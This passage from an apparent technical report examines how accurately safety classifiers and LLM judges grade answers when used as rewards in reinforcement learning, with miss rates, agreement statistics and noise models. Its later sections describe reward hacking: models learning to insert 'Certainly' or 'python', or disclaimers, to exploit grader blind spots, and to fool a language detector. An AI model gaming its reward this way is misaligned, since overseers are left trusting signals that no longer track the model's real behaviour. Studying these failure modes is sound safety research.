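Qwen3Guard caught all 33 unsafe answers on sexual crime and 29 of the 33 on child exploitation. But it also wrongly flagged 27 of the 87 safe answers on sexual crime (31%, 22–41%) and 31 of the 87 on child exploitation (36%, 26–46%). All of the benchmark's prompts are harmful, so a safe answer is a refusal, a warning or some other harmless reply, which is what safety training is supposed to reward. The false-alarm rates would be lower in ordinary output, for the reason given above, but the classifier would still be flagging good answers.

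As with Jev, accuracy is misleading for the child exploitation results. A developer who chose a grader by accuracy would rank Qwen3Guard last, although it caught 29 of the 33 unsafe answers. It scores 70.8%, below the 72.5% that a grader would get by calling every answer safe. PolyGuard scores 73.3% after catching 3 unsafe answers, and Llama Guard 4 scores 75.8% after catching 13.

OpenAI instead reports the area under the precision-recall curve for its moderation endpoint, which summarizes performance over every possible cutoff. A classifier that ranks every harmful text above every harmless one scores 1, and one that ranks texts at random scores about the share of harmful texts in the test. The endpoint scores 0.950 for sexual content and 0.872 for sexual content about minors, on public data from 2024 or earlier. The lower score may mean that the more serious category is harder to detect,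 or it may just reflect a smaller share of harmful texts. Neither score gives the miss rate at the cutoff a developer would use.

The endpoint's category for sexual content about minors covers text only. For images, OpenAI (2026) published a model card on November 16 for a separate classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, including images that are not in any database of known material. Such openness is unusual. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write that platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new material, despite calls for evidence that the classifiers work.

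According to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags from OpenAI's classifier on production images as new abuse material, which is a measure of its precision. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive images as OpenAI's existing system. The two figures are consistent, because if 52 flags find as much abuse as 100 did before, each flag is about twice as likely to be right.

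None of this gives a miss rate. A system that finds as many abusive images as the old one also misses about as many as the old one did, and nobody can tell how many without reviewing images that neither system flagged.

OpenAI built the classifier to detect images and rank them for human review, and the card doesn't show that anyone has used it as a training reward. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a group that makes free safety tools, explains that an organization is approved to use the classifier only if it can review flagged content and report it to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. A false alarm during such a review takes up some of a reviewer's time, but one during training would change the model before any reviewer saw it.

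### Violence

"Violence" covers at least three things that a safety reward might treat differently: instructions for hurting people, threats, and depictions. OpenAI's endpoint gives each its own score. Qwen3Guard puts instructions and depictions together under "violent" and lists threats with harassment and insults under "unethical acts". The MLCommons definition of violent crimes covers answers that enable, encourage or give instructions for them, but doesn't mention depictions.

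The definitions matter most for fiction and history. OpenAI's "violence" category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which includes an honest account of a battle. A developer who rewarded only answers that this endpoint didn't flag would teach a model to avoid the subject. Using only the scores for instructions and threats would solve this problem, but the endpoint appears to be weaker in those categories. Its area under the precision-recall curve is 0.875 for violence in general and 0.822 for graphic violence, but 0.725 for illicit advice involving violence, 0.711 for hateful threats and 0.637 for threats combined with harassment. The share of harmful text may differ between categories, which could account for some of the gap.

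Grading each form also requires different information. To grade instructions, a classifier must assess whether the steps would work. A thriller in which a character builds a bomb is a depiction, but it also contains instructions if the recipe is accurate, and checking that requires chemistry. Whether a sentence is a threat depends on who is speaking to whom. The same sentence may be a line of dialogue, a quotation in a police report or a message the user plans to send.

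SalamahBench uses the MLCommons definition of violent crimes, so this category mainly tests whether graders detect answers that help with or encourage such crimes. Qwen3Guard missed 10 of 60 unsafe answers in this category. It missed 8 of 63 answers about weapons of mass destruction (13%, 7–23%) and 5 of 58 about nonviolent crimes (9%, 4–19%). The intervals overlap heavily, but these counts don't suggest that violence is an easy category.

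Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, reach a more favorable conclusion about violence. They asked six general language models to judge GPT-4o-mini's answers to two groups of English prompts. The first had 56 prompts about overt harms such as violence, extremism, self-harm and crime. The second had 300 that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whether to hire someone. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether an answer was safe, alpha was 0.60 for overt harms and −0.04 for advice and decisions.

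This is good evidence that judges apply different standards to advice, but weak evidence that they can recognize violent content. GPT-4o-mini mostly answered the first group of prompts with refusals or standard disclaimers, so the judges rarely had to do more than label a refusal as safe. Without human labels, judges that made the same mistakes would also have scored well.

Even the result for advice may come largely from one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, and the other judges mostly disagreed. If one judge out of six called everything unsafe and the other five called everything safe, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of judges would agree, or 67%. Actual agreement was 74%. Alpha would be negative in that hypothetical case too, although each judge would be perfectly consistent.

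But individual judges were less consistent on advice than on overt harms. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the answers into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.80 for overt harms and 0.46 for advice and decisions, and Llama 3.3 had 0.79 and 0.51.

When GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers, it gave all 300 pieces of advice the same safety verdict in every language, which would make it useless as a reward signal here.

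Advice is plausibly harder to classify because financial advice is often unsafe for lacking a warning, whereas violent instructions are unsafe because of what they contain. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini's verdicts and found that it often overlooked missing disclaimers. In one case, neither an English answer nor its Hindi translation had a warning, but Gemini called the English version safe and the Hindi version unsafe for lacking one. Abdelnasser and colleagues left specialized advice out of their benchmark because they judged that current guard models couldn't reliably check for disclaimers. Their results therefore can't show whether guard models do better on violence than on advice.

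### Private data

The Qwen Team defines a privacy violation as the unauthorized sharing of sensitive details such as a name, address, phone number or medical record. MLCommons describes it as an answer revealing sensitive or non-public information without consent. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has no privacy category, so an answer that exposes somebody's address could pass it.

Both definitions depend on facts that are usually missing from the text. Suppose an answer states that Anna Berg lives at 14 Mill Street. She may be a character in a story, a dentist who advertises that address, a woman hiding from a former partner, or the user, who typed it two messages earlier. The policy model may also have made up the address, which could still belong to someone real. The conversation can reveal some of this, which is a reason to show it to the grader along with the answer. Checking whether the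 address is real and public requires a search, and finding out whether she agreed to share it may require asking her.

No amount of training will let a grader that is given only the text tell which of several similar-looking answers expose a real private address. If 100 answers look alike and 30 of them expose one, a grader that passes them all misses all 30, and one that flags them all raises 70 false alarms. Flagging some at random would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

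Answer-level miss rates for private data are scarce, and those from SalamahBench rest on 49 unsafe answers. Qwen3Guard missed 4 of them (8%, 3–19%), and Llama Guard 4 missed 43 of the 49. Qwen3Guard also wrongly flagged 15 of the 71 safe answers (21%, 13–32%). The experts who labeled the answers, like the guard models, had only the text to go on. A low miss rate here therefore means that a grader agrees with people about which answers look like violations.

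Developers can also use a span detector, a program that marks each piece of personal data in a text, such as a name or an account number. Companies typically use these tools to remove personal data from documents. Their recall is the share of such pieces they find, which differs from the share of harmful answers a grader catches. If a detector has a 95% chance of finding each piece, independently of the others, it would find all five pieces in an answer only 77% of the time, which is a problem for removing data. For a reward signal, finding one piece is enough to flag the answer, and the detector would almost never miss all five. It would still miss 5% of answers that reveal only a single address.

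The larger problem with span detectors is false alarms, because they detect the form of the data without assessing whether anyone has been exposed. A span detector would flag a dentist's advertised address as readily as the address of someone in hiding. Used directly as a reward, it would also penalize a model that declined to help with self-harm and instead gave the name and phone number of a counseling service.

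## When people and policies disagree about what is unsafe

Every miss rate compares a grader's verdicts with labels that somebody treated as correct. When a verdict and a label differ, one of them may be a mistake, the grader and the labeler may have followed different written policies, or a policy they both followed may not settle the case.

Policies differ even on ordinary subjects. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, point out that a request about alcohol is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries but fine elsewhere. If a user asks which wine goes with lamb and the chatbot suggests one, a grader that passes the answer is right under a policy that allows such requests but misses harm under a policy that treats them as unsafe.

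Other cases are unclear even under a single policy. Suppose a policy bans content that meaningfully helps someone commit a crime, and a chatbot refuses to explain how to break into a house but then lists the types of lock that burglars find easiest to open. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the list violates the policy.

Plain labeling mistakes often come from missing knowledge. In one of Alloula and colleagues' test prompts, a user asks whether the kid next door might help with "LeBron" for pocket money. The basketball player's name is recent slang for a sexual act, so the message concerns child abuse. Someone who didn't know the slang could easily label the message harmless, which would be wrong under any reasonable policy.

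More information can fix only the last kind of error. In Alloula and colleagues' tests, explaining new slang and events to the judges raised their average F1 by 0.06. In the wine case, the developer has to choose a policy instead, and in the lock case, the policy needs to be more precise.

Even a few mistaken labels can distort a miss rate when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the labelers recognize them all but also mark 18 of the 900 harmless answers (2%) as harmful. A grader that judged every answer correctly would then appear to miss 18 of 118 harmful answers, or 15%.

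### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

The Qwen Team added the "controversial" label to allow for differences between policies. People had labeled few controversial examples, so the team produced the label automatically, as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes:

1. The team split the training data into two halves.
2. On one half, it trained two models, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. This gave one model a strict standard and the other a loose one.
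3. Both models labeled the other half of the data. Where they disagreed, the example became "controversial".
4. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

The report contradicts itself about which mix of examples produces the strict model and which produces the permissive one. Extra safe examples made the model more permissive in the preliminary experiment, but the report describes them as producing the strict model in the final method. One of these is probably a mistake, but it doesn't affect the labels, which depend only on whether the two models disagree.

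This method finds examples near the models' boundary between safe and unsafe, which may not be the examples people find controversial. If both models fail to detect a kind of harm, they will both classify it as safe, even if people would disagree about it. An example that is obvious to people but hard for the models to classify may still be labeled controversial.

The "controversial" label counts as unsafe under the strict reading and safe under the loose one. The F1 scores below all come from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

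| Test set | What the model judges | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | prompts | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | prompts | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | prompts | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| SafeRLHF | answers | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| WildGuardTest | answers | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| BeaverTails | answers | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| XSTest | answers | 92.1 | 93.7 |

The loose reading lowers the score by 15 points on Aegis but raises it by more than 12 on the OpenAI set. The people who labeled Aegis evidently followed a stricter policy. A version of Qwen3Guard without the "controversial" label has only one boundary between safe and unsafe. On ToxicChat, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.1 without the label. With the label, it scored 66.2 under the strict reading and 80.9 under the loose one.

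The strict reading flags everything the loose one does and more, so its miss rate can never be higher, even where the loose reading has a higher F1. The strict reading's low F1 on the OpenAI set must therefore come from extra false alarms, meaning flagged content that the set's labelers would consider safe.

Whether "controversial" counts as safe or unsafe matters less for answers than for prompts. On answers, the two F1 scores differ by more than two points on only one of the seven English sets, SafeRLHF. The Qwen Team suggests that prompt policies vary more because some developers let borderline prompts through and trust the model to answer safely, while others block them at the start. The smaller difference on answers is good for training, which rewards answers. But two readings can have similar F1 scores even if one misses more unsafe answers and the other raises more false alarms. Most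 of the Arabic answers that Qwen3Guard flagged in a study by Abdelnasser and colleagues were only "controversial", so the choice of reading determines whether they count as unsafe.

Researchers also differ on whether to count "controversial" as unsafe. Abdelnasser and colleagues did, whereas Lee and colleagues counted it as safe when they used Qwen3Guard to measure the harm left during training. Miss rates from the two studies therefore use different definitions of harm.

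### Whether graders follow the policy they receive

One way to handle differing policies is to give the grader the right one. Alloula and colleagues tested how well this works with 13 judges, including three guard models and general models such as GPT-5.2. Their base policy covered five kinds of content, including self-harm and sexual content, and treated neutral information about most of them as safe. They then wrote two variants. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other treated any mention of the five subjects as unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm.

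On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed about 5% on average. Removing the base policy barely affected their accuracy, which suggests that they had mostly been applying standards learned in training. A developer who edits the policy and then uses such a judge as a reward may keep training the model towards the judge's old standards.

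The judges could follow unfamiliar rules in other circumstances. When the policy called only ball sports unsafe, most of them classified texts about sports and school subjects almost perfectly. But when the same policy required them to label seriously harmful prompts unrelated to sport as safe, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of the prompts wrong.

Alloula and colleagues also removed the word "safety" from the instructions and asked the judges to sort prompts into "category 1" and "category 2" under the same rules. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new policy. This suggests that the word itself triggers the learned standards.

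The trick is less reliable for answers, which matter more for a reward. The table below gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe items, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Answers from | Changed policy | Asked about safety | Asked about categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-language set | self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Four-language set | any mention unsafe | 68.4% | 49.4% |
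| Set with new slang and events | self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Set with new slang and events | any mention unsafe | 62.1% | 69.4% |

The neutral wording helped in three of the four cases, though sometimes by very little. In the fourth, it lowered the judges' accuracy to the level of guessing. A developer who wants to use it should first test it on answers labeled under the new policy.

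Long policies are difficult even for strong models. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) paired 1,000 conversations with policies of about 20 rules each and asked models to list exactly which rules each conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Its accuracy fell to 35.3% when some rules changed the effect of others. An exception might, for example, waive a legal disclaimer for a user facing a deadline, but require the chatbot to tell the user to stop work until a lawyer approves it. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the policies with invented concepts, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar ideas of safety, it got the whole list right in 12.9% of cases.

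These scores understate how useful the model could be as a grader. A reward usually depends only on whether an answer broke any rule, so a model that finds three of four broken rules would still flag the answer. But a model that applies a rule and overlooks its exception would penalize an acceptable answer.

### What gpt-oss-safeguard adds

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open model trained specifically to reason about a policy that the developer supplies at the time of judging, so the same model can apply different rules to different audiences. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced ready-made policies for teenage users, which developers can give to the model as prompts.

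According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the training improved the model's ability to apply several policies at once. In an internal test, each text came with multiple policies, and a model got credit only if it labeled the text correctly under every policy.

| Model | Texts with every label correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
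| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 32.1% |

A model that gets every policy right only 46% of the time can be much more accurate on each one. For example, if a test used eight policies and a model got each one right 91% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all eight right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. On two public test sets, the smaller model had F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.9.

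OpenAI also says that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels, and that it can be slow and expensive because it reasons before each verdict. The first limitation fits the results in *TRACE*, where three other guard models scored higher on final answers. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its internal equivalent of gpt-oss-safeguard should examine. The same arrangement in training would leave errors in the reward whenever the small classifiers failed to flag unsafe content.

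The reasoning helps show why the model gave a verdict, but it isn't a reliable record of the policy. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

### High agreement when harm is rare

Researchers often check a grader by comparing it with a second one. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models to recognize disguised harmful requests and measured the results with Llama Guard. They then had a DeepSeek-based judge check all 400 answers that one of the trained models gave to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

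| | Second judge: unsafe | Second judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

The two judges gave the same label to 361 of the 400 answers (90.25%), but 325 of those were labeled safe. Of the 62 answers that Llama Guard labeled unsafe, the second judge labeled only 36 (58%) unsafe. Labeling every answer safe would have matched Llama Guard on 84.5% of the 400.

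Cohen's kappa corrects for this problem. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each labeled the same share of answers unsafe as before, but chose them at random. Llama Guard labeled 15.5% of the answers unsafe and the second judge 12.25%, so they would agree on 76% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.9025 − 0.7605) / (1 − 0.7605), or 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

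Overall agreement also tends to rise as training makes harmful answers rarer, even if the judges get no better at recognizing them. If Llama Guard had labeled only 1.55% of the answers unsafe, and the second judge had agreed with its "safe" and "unsafe" labels at the same rates as before, overall agreement would have been 95.6%.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from different standards. In 252 cases, Llama Guard labeled the original model's answer unsafe and the trained model's answer safe. The second judge also labeled the trained model's answer safe in 246 of these, but it labeled the original answer unsafe in only 146 of those 246. Shen and colleagues read some of the answers and concluded that the second judge mainly had a higher threshold for labeling the original answers unsafe. Both judges' labels support the finding that the trained model was mostly safe on these prompts, but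 they differ on how much harm there was to remove. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was more accurate.

### Two people judge the missed answers

Lee and colleagues had two people independently label each of 200 answers under the MLCommons guidelines. The answers came from the last 50 steps of two runs that trained a Llama model with Jev's probability as the reward. Where the two annotators disagreed, the table below uses the label that a designated annotator gave.

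| Verdicts of the models | Answers | Finally labeled harmful | Labeled harmful by at least one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev confidently passed, Qwen3Guard flagged | 60 | 8 (13.3%) | 20 (33.3%) |
| Jev uncertain | 40 | 9 (22.5%) | 12 (30.0%) |
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both safe | 98 | 2 | not reported |

Jev confidently flagged the other two answers. A model-based check would identify the 60 answers in the top row as possible confident misses. People's final labels were "harmful" for only 8 of them (13.3%, with an interval of 5.0% to 23.3%), and for only 2 of the 18 (11.1%) that Qwen3Guard had labeled "unsafe" rather than "controversial". Counting every suspected miss as a real one would therefore overstate the number of misses by a factor of 7.5 for all 60 answers and 9 for the 18 "unsafe" ones.

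That factor applies only to answers that Qwen3Guard flagged. The audit also found two harmful answers among those that both models had called safe. Lee and colleagues estimate that 0.1% of the answers both models pass are harmful, but passed answers make up most of the policy model's output. Counting the harmful answers that both models missed would make the overall overstatement smaller.

The annotators' kappa was only 0.21. They agreed on about 85% of the answers both could judge, but they would have agreed on about 81% by chance because they called most answers harmless. The figures imply that both called the same answer harmful only about six times, compared with 29 disagreements.

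Lee and colleagues think the missed answers are borderline cases that people also find hard to classify. Of the ten confident misses, eight of which Qwen3Guard flagged, none was labeled harmful by both annotators. Two much stronger models, gpt-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each flagged only one of the ten, the same one. If most of these answers are borderline, rewarding them does less damage than the model-based estimates suggest.

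But the labels may be too noisy to tell. The 13.3% depends heavily on which annotator had the final say. Between them, the two annotators called 20 of the 60 flagged answers harmful, but never the same one, so giving the other annotator the final say would have raised the share to at least 12 of 60, or 20%. The stronger models' agreement is not conclusive either, since they may miss the same kinds of harm as Jev.

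The lack of overlap is also hard to explain by one annotator being stricter, because a stricter annotator would flag most of what the more lenient one flagged, plus some others. If the two had picked 8 and 12 of the 60 answers at random, they would have shared one or two on average, so zero overlap looks more like chance than like two annotators applying different thresholds on the same scale. They may have cared about different features of the answers, or one or both may have made many mistakes.

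The audit gives some evidence that obvious harm was rare in this group. If both annotators would have recognized it, finding none in 60 answers suggests that it made up less than about 5% of the group. The audit can't establish how many of the remaining answers were harmful. Having the annotators discuss their disagreements would help. An annotator who had overlooked a paragraph could correct the label, and any disagreement that remained would point to a gap in the policy.

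## Random errors and errors a model can learn to produce

An imperfect grader can still train a model well if its mistakes are random. Safe answers then get higher rewards on average than harmful ones, so training reduces harm, but more slowly than with a perfect grader. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the model may learn to produce whatever triggers them. In one arithmetic experiment, a model solved 85.6% of problems after training with a perfect checker, but only 0.6% after training with a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python".

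### The case for an imperfect grader

The optimistic argument rests on three premises:

1. The grader's errors are random. Once you know whether an answer is harmful, nothing else about the prompt or the answer changes the chance of an error.
2. The grader does better than chance, so a safe answer is more likely to earn the reward than a harmful one.
3. Training runs long enough, and nothing else holds the policy model back, such as a strong penalty for drifting from the original model.

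If all three hold, training pushes the share of harmful answers towards zero, even if the grader makes many errors.

The mathematics is short. Let $m$ be the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, and let an answer earn 1 if the grader labels it safe and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer then earns $m$ on average, and a safe one earns $1 - f$. If $s$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, both cases fit on one straight line:

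$$E[r \mid s] = m + (1 - m - f)\,s = m + J s$$

The slope $J$ is Youden's index, which here equals the gap in average reward between safe and harmful answers. A grader with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate gives harmful answers 0.10 on average and safe ones 0.90. Its errors shrink the gap from 1 to 0.80, but safe answers still score higher on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $m$ (the miss rate) and leaves the gap unchanged.

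GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. If a share $p$ of the answers is harmful, the average reward is $q = 1 - f - Jp$, and $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. On average, a safe answer's advantage is $J/\sigma$ higher than a harmful answer's.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to derive an equation for how the share of bad answers changes during training:

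$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. The share of bad answers falls towards zero if $J$ is positive, has no tendency to move either way if $J$ is zero, and rises until bad answers take over if $J$ is negative. When half of the answers are bad, the grader with a 10% rate of each error reduces them at 80% of the speed of a perfect grader.

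The equation assumes small updates and no penalty for drift. With a penalty, Rad and colleagues show that the share of bad answers settles at a level where the reward and the penalty balance. For a grader with $J$ above zero, this level is between zero and the original model's share. A noisy grader can then leave more bad answers than a perfect one, however long the training lasts.

### Experiments with random errors

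Most tests of this argument use code or mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. In these tests, a miss is a wrong answer the grader accepts, and a false alarm is a correct answer it rejects.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program the model wrote against the problem's tests, then randomly flipped some of the verdicts. Each run had 1,410 training steps and no drift penalty, and they ran every setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

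| J | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changed where the equation predicts. Every run with a noisy grader was still behind the run with a perfect grader when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy runs eventually catch up.

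At a $J$ of 0.3, misses did more damage than false alarms. About 87% of the programs were wrong at the start, so a grader that accepted 70% of wrong programs rewarded most of each group, and a correct program hardly stood out. The grader that made only false alarms gave few rewards, but only to correct programs. Learning should initially be about 2.3 times as fast with that grader according to the equation, or about 1.2 times as fast when the calculation is repeated for groups of eight answers, the size used in the experiment.

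The same calculation gives the opposite result when most answers are already good, as they may be in safety training. If only 10% of answers are harmful, the grader that makes only misses should reduce harm about 1.3 times as fast as the one that makes only false alarms, again in groups of eight. The grader that makes only misses rewards nearly every answer and gives zeros only to harmful ones. So a random miss isn't always worse than a random false alarm.

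Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found even more tolerance of random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and, for a random share of the groups, inverted every test result in the group. With 20% of groups inverted ($J$ = 0.6), the average test score late in training was within one percentage point of the 89.0% the model reached with correct results. With 30% inverted, it was 2 points lower. The model's best score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. These are averages over a few runs, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

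Inverting the results of a whole group is a mild error because it reverses every advantage in the group, and a correct group elsewhere can cancel the effect. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual programs, a 10% error rate lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, whereas inverting whole groups lowered it to 89.1%. A guard model is more likely to misjudge one answer in a group than to get all of them backwards.

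Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runs with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy model reached a best score of 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges had a recall above 90%, so they rejected few correct programs, but the smaller one had lower precision. This suggests that the problem was the incorrect programs it accepted, although there was only one run per judge. The researchers say their results don't establish robustness to persistent biases.

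Even for random errors, $J$ does not fully predict how well a model learns. In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for some questions in a mathematics dataset. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a standard test, against 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another experiment, completely random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. $J$ was zero for the random rewards, so the model should have learned nothing from them. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have already seen the test questions.

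### J for three guard models

Abdelnasser and colleagues labeled Arabic answers on sexual content, and $J$ can be calculated for each of three guard models using those labels. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals.

| Guard model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 11% | 27% | 0.62 | 0.49 to 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 69% | 3% | 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
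| PolyGuard | 91% | 4% | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.14 |

If these errors were random, Qwen3Guard would be a usable reward signal. Training would need about 1.6 times as many steps as with a perfect grader, ignoring the effect of $\sigma$. The rough corrected rates for ordinary output (53% misses and 4% false alarms) give a lower $J$ of 0.43.

Llama Guard 4 would need about 3.5 times as many steps. Its error rates are close to those of one grader in Rad and colleagues' experiment. That grader accepted 70% of wrong programs, and training with it produced a gain of 1.8 points instead of 8.0. PolyGuard would need about 20 times as many steps, and the data don't rule out that it does no better than chance.

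However, guard models' errors are not well described as random. Their miss rates vary with the style of an answer, which a policy model can change, so the probability of a miss depends partly on the policy model.

### When a blind spot pays better than safety

A classifier with a high overall $J$ can still give one type of harmful answer a higher reward than safe behavior. The derivation below is this report's own, not a published result.

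Suppose a grader has a blind spot and passes every harmful answer that comes with a medical disclaimer. It also flags each safe answer with probability $f$. A disclaimed harmful answer then earns 1 and a safe answer earns $1 - f$ on average. For this type of harm, the gap between safe and harmful answers is

$$J_{\text{local}} = (1 - f) - 1 = -f$$

This local $J$ is negative whenever the grader raises any false alarms. The overall $J$ is an average of these local values, weighted by how common each type is among the harmful answers, so a rare type barely affects it. Suppose 5% of harmful answers have the disclaimer, and the grader misses all of those and 5% of the others. If the false-alarm rate $f$ is 10%, the overall miss rate is 9.75% and $J$ is 0.80. The grader with random errors at the start of this section has the same $J$, but training with the two graders can end very differently.

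A formula in Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, shows where such training leads. If training maximizes the reward minus a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy model is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\rho$ is the original model, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer. The formula multiplies the original share of each kind of answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets training move the model further from $\rho$ to increase reward.

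Suppose 70% of the original model's answers are safe, and these earn an average reward of 0.90. Another 28.5% are harmful and lack the disclaimer, with an average reward of 0.05. The remaining 1.5% are harmful but include the disclaimer, and their average reward is 1.

| Penalty strength β | Answers that are harmful | Harmful answers missed | Overall J | All answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
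| Before training | 30% | 10% | 0.80 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 87% | 0.03 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 14% | nearly 100% | −0.10 | 9% |
| 0.025 | 54% | nearly 100% | −0.10 | 5% |

With a strong penalty, training mostly succeeds, and harm falls from 30% to 4%. With a weaker penalty, harm grows again because the disclaimed answers replace safe ones. The share of flagged answers keeps falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the grader's verdicts would see steady improvement. The grader doesn't change, but its $J$ falls because the policy model now writes different answers.

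Disclaimed answers have an advantage over safe ones only because the grader sometimes flags safe answers. Without these false alarms, both would earn the same reward, and training would favor neither. The advantage also disappears if the policy model can give some kind of safe answer that the grader always passes, such as a flat refusal. Training would still not remove the disclaimed answers, because of the grader's blind spot, but they would no longer displace the safe ones.

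### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested learnable errors by training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from another developer, to add and subtract decimals (for example, 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756). A program can check such answers perfectly, so the researchers could add one flaw at a time to the reward and track both the flawed reward and the true one. Training lasted 500 steps, with four answers to each problem.

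The table shows the share of new problems each model solved on its first attempt. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%, with the same sampling settings as in training.

| Flaw in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
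| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues had predicted, though OLMo still finished several points behind. Systematic false alarms also caused delays, but the models could learn to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejected. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every English answer, so its false-alarm rate started near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

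Systematic misses did lasting damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its miss rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy plateaued. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The model put it at the start of otherwise normal solutions, and soon making them more accurate earned no more reward.

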